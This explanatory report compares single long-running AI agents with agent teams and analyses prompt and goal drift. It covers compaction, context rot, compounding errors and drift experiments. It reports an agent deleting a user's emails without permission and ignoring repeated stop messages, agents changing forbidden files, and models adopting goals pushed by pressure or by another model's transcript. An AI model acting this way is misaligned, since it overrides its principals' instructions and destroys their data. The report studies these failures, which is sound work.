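# One long-running AI agent or a team of agents for multi-phase research, and how to stop an agent losing track of its goal

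## What is being compared, and what is prompt drift?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading the result of each action before it chooses the next. People now give agents work that takes hours and has several stages. Research is a typical case, with stages for reading the literature, planning a study, running it, analysing the results and writing them up. A single agent can do the whole job, planning its own steps over hundreds of turns, or a team of agents can share it, each with a narrower part. The choice matters partly because agents on long runs sometimes stop following their instructions, a failure called prompt drift. The two designs expose an agent to it in different ways.

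### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and it works only from the text it is given. It cannot open a file or run a program, so the software around it, called the harness, does this for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, some facts about the computer it is working on, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to run. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool.

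Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. In the first turn, the agent runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports to the user in one sentence. Here, a turn is one pass of the loop, from the model's output to the tool's result, and GitHub counts turns the same way for its Copilot agent. Bolin uses the word for everything between a user's message and the final answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, so turn counts from different companies are comparable only if they use the same unit. The single pass is more useful for long runs because the user may speak only once.

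### How the context grows

A model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The harness keeps adding text and at first deletes nothing, so the context at turn *t* holds about *P* + (*t* − 1)*k* tokens, where *P* is the size of the opening prompt and *k* is the average number of tokens added per turn. The model reads the whole context at every turn, so over *n* turns it reads a total of about *nP* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With an opening prompt of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn, the context is 104,000 tokens at turn 100, but the model has read 5.45 million tokens in total. After 200 turns, the total is 20.9 million.

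Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth. Codex reduces its effect by starting each prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, so the server can reuse earlier work and the computation needed to run the model grows roughly linearly. This saves time and money but doesn't shorten the text the model has to work from.

That length cannot exceed the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. As a run approaches this limit, the harness makes room by compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary or with pointers to files. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary itself. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, it keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. A lighter form of compaction only clears old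 tool results. Codex also used to ask for a plain summary, but now calls a dedicated service that returns a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted.

Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost during compaction, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the harness inserts into every request. This matters for any long task because the user normally states the objective at the beginning, the part of the context that is compacted first.

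### A research task in five phases

In an invented study, a user wants to know whether the length of the learning-rate warm-up matters for language models with fewer than 100 million parameters. (Warm-up is the start of training, when the size of each update to the model rises from almost zero to its full value.) The prompt also sets three rules. Every configuration must be trained five times from different random starting points, or seeds. Nobody may look at the held-out test data before the analysis. The paper must report the answer even if warm-up makes no difference.

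The finished plan calls for six warm-up lengths on three model sizes, for a total of 18 configurations and 90 training runs. The turn and token counts below are also invented, to give a sense of proportion.

| Phase | What the work consists of | Turns (invented) | Tokens added (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Searching, and reading 25 papers | 60 | 180,000 |
| Plan | Choosing configurations, writing the protocol | 15 | 20,000 |
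| Experiments | Launching 90 runs, reading logs, repairing crashes | 180 | 240,000 |
| Analysis | Statistics, plots, checks | 50 | 70,000 |
| Paper | Drafting and revising | 45 | 90,000 |
| Total | | 350 | 600,000 |

Suppose the model has a window of 200,000 tokens and each compaction leaves a summary of 10,000. The window first fills just as the plan is finished, so the agent begins its experiments from a summary of what it read and decided. It fills again about four fifths of the way through the experiments, and a third time while the agent is writing the paper. Real sessions can be much longer. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collects 57 sessions that users ran in Claude Code and Codex, most of them software work. One took 9,643 agent steps, and 42 of the 57 went through at least one compaction.

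### One agent or several

A single agent works through all five phases in one continuing context. When a training run crashes, the agent can still consult the reasons behind the plan, unless a compaction has removed them.

An agent team is two or more agents with separate contexts. One form is an orchestrator with subagents. A lead agent splits the task, starts another agent for each part, and assembles what they return. Anthropic's research system works this way. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens on its part and return a summary that is often 1,000 to 2,000 tokens long. If five subagents shared the reading for the warm-up study, the orchestrator would receive roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens instead of the 180,000 that fill the single agent's window, but it would have no information about the 25 papers beyond those summaries.

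A role pipeline fixes the agents' specialities and their order in advance. A literature agent passes a review to a planner, the planner passes a protocol to an experimenter, and so on through the analyst to the writer. Each message or file passed on is a handoff, so five agents in a row need four handoffs.

Agents can also work as peers around a shared task list, which Anthropic offers in Claude Code as agent teams. A lead session draws up the tasks, and its teammates claim them, mark them as in progress or completed, and message one another directly. A teammate cannot claim a task until the tasks it depends on are finished. A new teammate receives the project's standing files and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. The five phases of the warm-up study mostly have to follow one another, so such a team would spend much of its time waiting. Anthropic recommends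 a single session or subagents for sequential work.

The two designs overlap. A single agent loses information at every compaction, then works from a summary that serves much the same purpose as a handoff between agents. In a team, the designer chooses the points at which this happens, whereas compaction happens whenever the context window fills.

The members of an agent team often run the same model, although they are usually described as specialised. A teammate in Claude Code uses the lead's current model unless the user or a configuration file names another. A definition file makes it a "security reviewer", and can restrict its tools and add some paragraphs to its instructions. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes many multi-agent setups as based on "fancy prompts", and predicts that this will not last. Specialising helps mainly by keeping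 material an agent doesn't need out of its context. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani gives the example of a testing agent that has the testing in its context but not the three-hour planning discussion. Comparing one agent with a team of this sort therefore mostly means comparing ways of arranging contexts, with the underlying ability held equal.

Researchers studied teams of agents before companies built them into products. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 3*, starts with a cluster of papers from 2023. In one of them, CAMEL, two language models played an instructor and an assistant and talked until the task was done, with only the wording of their prompts to keep them on it. Researchers continued to build role-playing teams through 2024. In June 2025, two companies published posts with opposite messages within days of each other. Cognition, which makes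 the coding agent Devin, argued in "Don't Build Multi-Agents" that agents do not pass context to one another effectively, while Anthropic explained how it had built a team of agents for research. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, thought the posts had a lot in common, since Cognition was concerned with writing code and Anthropic mainly with reading, which is easier to do in parallel. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, also doubted that they conflicted, because Cognition's proposal included a separate model for compressing the context, which already makes two agents. In April 2026, Cognition announced that it had built a few multi-agent flows into Devin. By then the main coding products were adding such features too. Claude Code has agent teams, which are still experimental and off by default, and the code editor Cursor has been able to run a list of independent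 tasks in parallel since May 2026, as Talekar describes in *The Truth About Multi-Agent Workflows*.

### Two kinds of prompt drift

Prompt drift occurs when a long-running agent's behaviour moves away from what its original prompt asked for, even though the prompt hasn't changed. The terminology varies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, called it "instruction drift" and found it within eight rounds of conversation in chatbots of that period. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses the term "context drift" and gives the example of a summariser that gradually loses the tone its user requested. Some software vendors use "prompt drift" differently. Arize's *What Is Prompt Drift?* applies it to the edits that people make to a prompt over months until nobody fully understands it.

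Goal drift is the kind of drift in which an agent's actions stop serving its assigned objective. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files. It keeps to them at first but later changes files in forbidden directories. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) mentions a thorough literature review, which is a means to a successful research project but which an agent might come to treat as the goal. In the warm-up study, an agent could begin by measuring the effect of warm-up and later tune its models for the lowest possible error instead.

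Register drift is a change in how the agent answers, whether or not it still pursues its goal. Ding and colleagues, who call it persona drift, asked models about their favourite programming language. A model may reply that it has no preferences in a fresh chat, but name Python and praise its instant feedback after a long coding session.

To measure the effect, they froze one long session at 12 points, asked a copy of it unrelated questions each time, and compared the answers with those the same model gave after meaningless filler of equal length. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept to the usual assistant manner. On the questions closest to coding, 17 of 23 models shifted by 0.30 points or more. All of them were reading a transcript produced by a Claude model, so the figure measures the effect of a transcript the model didn't write and may not apply to an agent's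 own history. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since judges from five model families disagreed even about the direction of the average shift over the full set of sessions. The pattern over time was more consistent. The change was already there at the first checkpoint, declined slightly afterwards, and hardly moved when the harness compacted the context, so it was not the gradual change that "drift" suggests.

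The changed manner did not seem to make the work worse either. When the models continued the same coding task, their next tool call was more accurate after the real session than after an unrelated one, probably because the real session contained the relevant files and error messages. An agent that has become chatty about Python may still be pursuing its original goal, so register drift is poor evidence of goal drift.

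### Drift, inability and unclear instructions

Suppose the agent in the warm-up study trains its first twelve configurations five times each, as the prompt requires, but trains the last six only once. This looks like drift, but the cause is inability if the last six are the largest models and a fresh agent with the same instructions can't train them reliably either. If the prompt had asked only for "enough" repetitions, the agent might have interpreted it in a way the user didn't intend.

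Arike and colleagues compared each agent's test run with a baseline run to separate drift from inability. The agents managed a simulated stock portfolio under an assigned goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. In the test run, emails and news items put pressure on them to pursue a competing goal, such as profit. The baseline run had no such pressure. The drift score is the proportion of the available budget invested in stocks that serve the assigned goal in the baseline run, minus the same proportion in the test run, or zero if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in such stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. An agent that cannot tell low-emission companies from high-emission ones does badly in both runs and scores close to zero.

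Menon and colleagues, who used the same simulation with newer models, found that some agents wrote messages supporting the assigned goal but still received a drift score above zero. The transcripts suggested that the instructions were unclear, because the prompt did not say outright that the budget to be used included shares the agent already held. When the prompt stated this, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently perfect adherence, though most of the other models changed little. Menon and colleagues leave open whether the agents had been truly uncertain or had chosen the reading that suited their existing preferences.

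Some cases are hard to classify. In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, agents took over a run from an older model and had to switch from cutting emissions to maximising profit. Most named the new goal correctly and invested each new quarter's money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental shares already in the portfolio. The researchers count this as drift because the prompt was explicit by then and the same models had recovered perfectly in other settings. That is reasonable, but it means that asking an agent what its goal is can't rule out drift.

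## What happens to an agent as its context fills?

As an agent's context fills, its original instructions can lose their effect, either because they are still there but surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of other text, or because compaction has removed them. The agent's outward behavior doesn't show which of the two has happened.

### Why a model can overlook text in its context

A language model produces each token using attention, which scores every token in the context for relevance to the current step, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the tokens according to those weights. Because the total is fixed, every extra token takes a little weight from the rest. If one important token has *r* times the weight of each of *n* others, its share of the total is *r*/(*r* + *n*). When *r* is 1,000, that share is 50% among 1,000 other tokens but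 about 1% among 100,000.

To get back to 50%, *r* would have to rise to 100,000. Because weights grow exponentially with scores, the token's lead in score only has to go from 6.9 to 11.5. Models can learn to produce a lead that large, and they repeat the calculation many times in parallel, so a longer context makes the job harder but doesn't set a fixed limit.

The position of information in the context also matters. The 2023 paper "Lost in the Middle" found that models of the time made best use of information near the beginning or end of their context. By that measure, the user's objective is well placed because it normally comes first, but a rule the user adds halfway through a run is not.

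The surrounding text can also mislead the model. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes "pollution", where earlier errors and distracting material interfere with later answers, and "dilution", where useful information sits among more and more irrelevant history. It also describes "attention drift", where a standing instruction loses influence as the topic changes. In its example, a user tells a model to begin every response with the letter "o". The model complies when the next question is about unjust laws, then answers a question about sport sensibly but with the wrong first letter. The rule about test data in the warm-up study could lose influence in the same way, because the agent spends much of its time repairing a crashed training run, which has nothing to do with that rule.

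A 2025 study by Chroma, a database company, popularised the name "context rot" for the overall effect. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Schmid (2025) defined it as a fall in performance as the window fills, even far below the technical limit, and advised that most models worked well only below about 256,000 tokens.

### Scores at a million tokens

That advice dates from December 2025, and newer models have made it outdated, at least for finding information. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In GraphWalks, the model reads a network as a long list of links and has to trace paths through it. In the harder version, it has to do a breadth-first search, working outwards from one node, level by level. The F1 score for this version, out of 100, penalises both missing and wrong nodes.

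| Test | Model | Score at shorter length | Score at up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 |

The MRCR scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, and Agentpedia gives the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, thought that OpenAI might have overcome one of the lasting problems with long contexts. That seems right for retrieval. Mythos 5 also scores 97.5 at a million tokens on the easier version of GraphWalks, which only requires finding the nodes that link directly to a given one. However, it still loses almost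 12 points between 256,000 tokens and a million when it has to combine many scattered pieces.

Both tests end with a question that specifies what to look for, but an agent has to apply its instructions without a reminder. At turn 250 of the warm-up study, nobody asks the agent what the user said about test data, so a model could score 100% on MRCR and still break the rule. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks, which is closer to what a research agent needs. The model's context window holds one million tokens, so such a run presumably also depends on the notes it keeps.

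### When the task arrives in pieces

Models can also perform worse when the context is short. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) found large drops in performance in conversations of fewer than 20,000 tokens, most of them under 8,000. The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. The tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. One maths problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long the boy will take to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over the following turns.

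A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The tested model could answer at any turn and was scored on its best attempt, which gave it an advantage over the single-turn version, where it had only one attempt. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. They tested 15 models and ran every combination of model, instruction and condition ten times, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

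Scores were 39% lower on average when the instruction came in pieces. When models got the same pieces all at once in a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on tool calls and from 90.2 to 64.3 on maths.

Laban and colleagues compared the ten runs of each instruction, calling the 90th percentile of the scores "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to about 50 points. The models could usually still do the task, but often didn't. Splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause this. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' output made them more reliable with complete instructions, but unreliability was still around 30 points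 with split ones.

Laban and colleagues trace the failures mainly to early answers. A model fills in missing details with assumptions, proposes a full solution, and keeps building on it even when the user's next message contradicts it. It also gives too much weight to the first and last turns. The two models tested that reason in writing before they answer, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions that the model could later mistake for the user's requirements.

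In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability, and they object to calling it unreliability. The small fall in aptitude supports their claim about ability, though the distinction is of little help to a user whose task fails.

The models in the study are now old. The committee that gave the paper one of two Outstanding Paper awards for 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, discussed this concern but considered the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Later results are mostly consistent with those conclusions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the test with newer models. On a scale from 0 to 1, they found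 a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. They scored only the final reply, so these figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same kind of loss on questions that require several linked facts, whether or not the model could search for documents.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replayed each finished conversation with the same user messages but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, 303 of 595 failed conversations then succeeded and 195 of 1,329 successful ones failed, a net gain of 108 in 1,924. Shorter text does not explain the gain, because in a subset of 264 conversations, padding the replacements to the original length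 improved results almost as much as leaving them short (0.068 and 0.069).

The benefit depended heavily on the task. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.223, but scores on code fell by 0.133, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain work worth keeping. The researchers also took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of these conversations, there was at least one reply whose replacement raised the score. How close that reply was to the end made almost no difference, so deleting the oldest text first would not reliably remove the harmful reply.

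A research agent usually gets its whole objective at the start, which resembles the condition in which models did well. But its evidence arrives in pieces, and it writes interim conclusions into its own context. If the agent in the warm-up study decides after three configurations that warm-up makes no difference, that conclusion is still in its context when it reads the results of the other fifteen. Neither experiment tested runs like this, but both give a reason to keep early conclusions out of the context, or at least to mark them as provisional.

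### How errors add up over many steps

Even a small error rate matters in a long run. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. With 99% reliability per step, an agent has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and a 3% chance of completing the 350 turns of the warm-up study. With 99.9% reliability per step, those chances rise to 90% and 70%.

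Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a model with per-step reliability *p* can complete about ln *s*/ln *p* steps with an overall success rate of *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. So a gain of 0.9 percentage points, which would barely show on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

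One experiment tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when the models had to answer without thinking first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, had a less than 50% chance of having made no mistakes by turn 15.

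Accuracy per step also fell as the run went on, so Sinha and colleagues tested whether the cause was the length of the history or the errors in it. They wrote artificial histories with chosen error rates and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Adding errors to the history made all of these models less accurate, including the largest. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. The researchers report the same effect in more realistic agent tests, including a simulated household and a web shop.

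Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning models still got lost in the conversations of Laban and colleagues, probably because they had to go back over earlier turns to put the task together, and those turns mixed the model's own assumptions with the user's requirements.

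The same study measured how many steps a thinking model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% reliability per step. However, these were 2025 models doing a simple sum, and a research task can go wrong in many more ways.

The 37% figure is too high for a real agent if reliability declines as the context grows, and too low if the work can survive a few errors. Self-conditioning doesn't change the figure, because the formula already counts a run as lost at the first error. It matters in work that could otherwise tolerate some errors. One mislabelled result among the 90 training runs might not change the paper's answer, but an agent that uses the faulty entry as a pattern for the next forty could easily reach the wrong answer.

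The figure is too low if the agent notices and repairs its errors. If it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches nine out of ten before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps go wrong for good, and the chance of completing the warm-up study rises from 3% to 70%. But the agent can catch an error only if something reveals it. A crashed run produces an error message, and a program with a bug may fail its tests. Looking at the held-out test data produces no error message and may even make the results look better. Other things being equal, a long run is therefore more likely to end with an unrepaired rule violation than with a broken program.

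### What compaction drops

Some forms of compaction lose more information than others. When a pointer to a file replaces text in the context, the agent can open the file again, but it cannot recover the full text from a summary. Schmid therefore recommends summarising only when pointers no longer free enough space.

OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. An agent that loses such a detail may repeat work. In the warm-up study, it might retry a setting that has already crashed the largest model twice. That would waste computing time, but the mistake would be visible because the model would crash again.

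Losing a standing instruction is more serious. Any method that keeps what seems relevant to the current topic will tend to leave out a rule that applies to every topic. Hong and colleagues built a system that retrieves old exchanges by their similarity to the current question and stores standing instructions separately. When they removed the separate store, their measure of instruction adherence fell from 8.18 to 1.95. They also tested rolling summaries on conversations of more than 60 turns, where answers scored 1.49 out of 10, against 6.32 with the full history. The model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters, and frontier models write much better summaries. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, found that GPT-5's performance changed little after compaction, while open models were much less stable. It also found that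 the failures after compaction were of a different kind from those in a long, uncompacted context.

Losses can accumulate over successive compactions. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving a given rule, the rule has an 86% chance of surviving the three compactions in the warm-up study and a 36% chance of surviving twenty. The true chances could be higher, because a rule stated clearly in the first summary may be more likely to survive the next compaction. But unless a copy of the rule exists outside the context, the agent can't restore a lost rule by checking its work, because the text it would check against is gone.

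In the best-known case, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected the agent OpenClaw to an email inbox in February 2026. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction", as Yue wrote in a post that Willison quotes. It then began deleting messages.

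Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Fortune (2026) quotes a speaker at an industry congress who said the whole inbox was gone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is also less certain than most retellings suggest. Compaction is Yue's own explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions that could be found in the agent's files, and had not worked out whether any remained. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why it continued through three messages Yue sent between 6:01 and 6:03 that evening telling it to stop.

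## Do agents drift from their goal, and what makes them drift?

It is unclear whether the agent in Yue's inbox lost its instruction or failed to follow it. Experiments can separate these cases by keeping the instruction in the context for the whole run. When researchers did this with models from 2024, the agents often gave up their assigned goal under pressure. Newer models rarely do, but they are still prone to narrower failures, such as breaking a rule from much earlier in the run or continuing the bad habits in another agent's transcript.

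### A fund manager under pressure

Arike and colleagues designed their stock-trading simulation so that the agent could not achieve both high profit and low emissions. Companies that grow fast also emit a lot of carbon, while the clean ones hardly grow. The agent's prompt makes either profit or low emissions its goal. The agent manages the portfolio of an invented hedge fund. Each step represents a quarter of a year, and the agent starts it with a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts. It can use tools to look up a company's emissions, buy or sell stocks, and check what the fund owns.

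The experiment has four settings. In the baseline, the agent starts with an empty portfolio and no one pressures or distracts it. In the pressure setting, it works for 30 steps while receiving news articles about rivals who do better with the opposite strategy, emails of complaint from investors and staff, and requests from colleagues for help with unrelated problems. If the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, it also receives articles praising its new direction. None of these messages contains an order to change its goal.

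In the goal-switching setting, the agent pursues a temporary goal before its real one. For example, it might maximise profit until the fund reaches $5 billion, then cut emissions for the remaining 10 steps. Nobody tells the agent when to switch, so it has to keep checking the fund's size. The last setting combines the two settings, so the agent also faces pressure to stay with the temporary goal.

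The drift score described earlier, drift through action, covers only purchases, added up over the steps being tested. Goal switching needs a second score, drift through inaction, because the agent leaves the temporary phase holding the wrong stocks and has to sell them. This score is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run. An agent that ends with 45% of its portfolio in high-emission companies, compared with 5% in the baseline run, scores 0.4.

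The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. With a weak prompt, which only stated the goal, all four drifted under pressure. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift under pressure almost disappeared with a strong prompt, which added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal completely.

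The gap between the two prompts probably overstates the effect of the pressure. The baseline runs always used the strong prompt, so the weak-prompt scores also include any effect of the wording alone. An agent told only to maximise profit could also reasonably think it should take angry investors into account. While writing the messages, the researchers noticed that appeals to helpfulness, such as an email about pensioners who would lose money, worked better than blunt demands.

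Goal switching was harder, even with the strong prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four, bought the right stocks in all 240 of its switching runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens). Its few lapses were failures to sell. All the models were worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku kept more of its old portfolio the longer the temporary phase had lasted, though almost all its new purchases were still correct.

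### Imitation of earlier turns

Arike and colleagues then tested whether agents drifted after a switch because the prompt was by then far back in the context. They replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower than after the real phase, so distance alone explained little of the drift.

Another possible cause of drift was that the agent was imitating its own earlier turns. To test this, the researchers kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced the agent's turns and the tool results with random strings. An agent that copied this pattern would produce more nonsense and be unable to trade, which counts as maximum drift. Agents drifted more when the context held more of these nonsense turns, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the original runs.

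Imitation would also explain why agents with a strong prompt could withstand pressure but not a change of goal. An agent that starts well can keep copying its own good decisions under pressure, but after its goal changes, it has to do the opposite of what it did in dozens of earlier turns. The mechanism resembles self-conditioning on past errors. However, most of the correlations in this test were not statistically significant, and copying gibberish differs from copying a purposeful strategy. Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

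They also swapped transcripts between their best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run begun by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing a run by GPT-4o mini, bought the wrong stocks for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they raised the question of whether drift can spread from one agent to another, which matters for any team of agents.

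### Drift inherited from a transcript

Menon and colleagues studied that question with models released up to late 2025. The older score adds up purchases over the whole period, so an early mistake stays in it. They changed the score so that an agent could recover from a mistake. If *A* is the money in stocks that serve the goal, *M* the money in stocks that oppose it and *T* the total, drift at a given step is 0.5 − 0.5(*A* − *M*)/*T*. An agent scores 0 with everything in the right stocks, 1 with everything in the wrong stocks, and 0.2 with 80% in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones. Because the scores differ, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

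Under the original pressure, with profit as the goal and a strong prompt, every newer model showed no drift or almost none over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted. They then had each newer model continue one of GPT-4o mini's drifting runs for 10 steps, with the same pressure and the original goal still in the prompt. The table summarises this takeover test and two others.

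| Model | Continues a drifting run | Adopts a reversed goal | Follows the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopts the drift | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Names the goal, recovers only partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Adopts some of the drift | No | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Names the goal, recovers only partly | Yes | More often than without thinking |
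| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | No | Second only to the GPT models |

Part of this inherited drift comes from the portfolio. A model that takes over inherits the environmental shares GPT-4o mini has bought, so it starts with a high drift score and has to sell them to lower it. This could explain why the thinking models that named the right goal recovered only partly, but not why Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse after they took over. In one transcript, Qwen3-235B described an energy company's shares as central to the fund's "commitment to sustainability", although its prompt still included the instruction to ignore emissions.

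Results varied widely between runs of the same model, which suggests that small differences in the context can decide whether it recovers. A longer history also made recovery harder. In a version where the goal changed, GPT-4o mini spent 16 or 32 steps cutting emissions, then 10 more in which it should have gone back to pursuing profit, before a newer model took over. When the emissions phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently got back to zero drift within 10 steps. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did.

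Models can also be misled by their own history. In the goal-reversal test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept buying for profit. The thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually noticed, and in one run it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and started selling the high-emission stocks. This is a harsh test, because a real user would normally announce a new goal, but it shows that a correct prompt at the top of the context can have less influence than 15 steps of contrary behaviour below it.

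A developer can't predict how well an agent will resist drift on a long run from a quick test of whether it follows the system prompt over a conflicting user message. The researchers ran such a test by adding a user message that directly contradicted the system goal. The GPT models always followed the system prompt and also resisted drift. But Qwen3-235B, the next best at following the system prompt, was among the worst in the takeover test, and the Gemini models nearly always followed the user's message but had no trouble with the reversed goal.

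Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room. Its goal is to put insured patients first, whatever their condition, and the pressure comes from reports of deaths, complaints and threats of bad publicity. Keeping to this goal means letting critically ill people wait, so a low drift score doesn't indicate good behaviour. Most of the newer models kept to the goal for 45 steps, and when they took over a drifting run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, with fewer tools and choices, though the length of the runs and the models' own values may also have contributed. If they are right about complexity, the portfolio simulation is a better guide to how agents would drift in a research project.

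### Pressure that matches a model's values

Newer models seemed almost immune to pressure in the fund simulation, but a test with coding agents was less reassuring. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 12 programming requests in a small codebase, along with a standing rule that favoured one value over another. One rule told it to save time by relying on a cached login instead of rechecking the user's credentials before each sensitive operation. The code contained comments in favour of doing the opposite.

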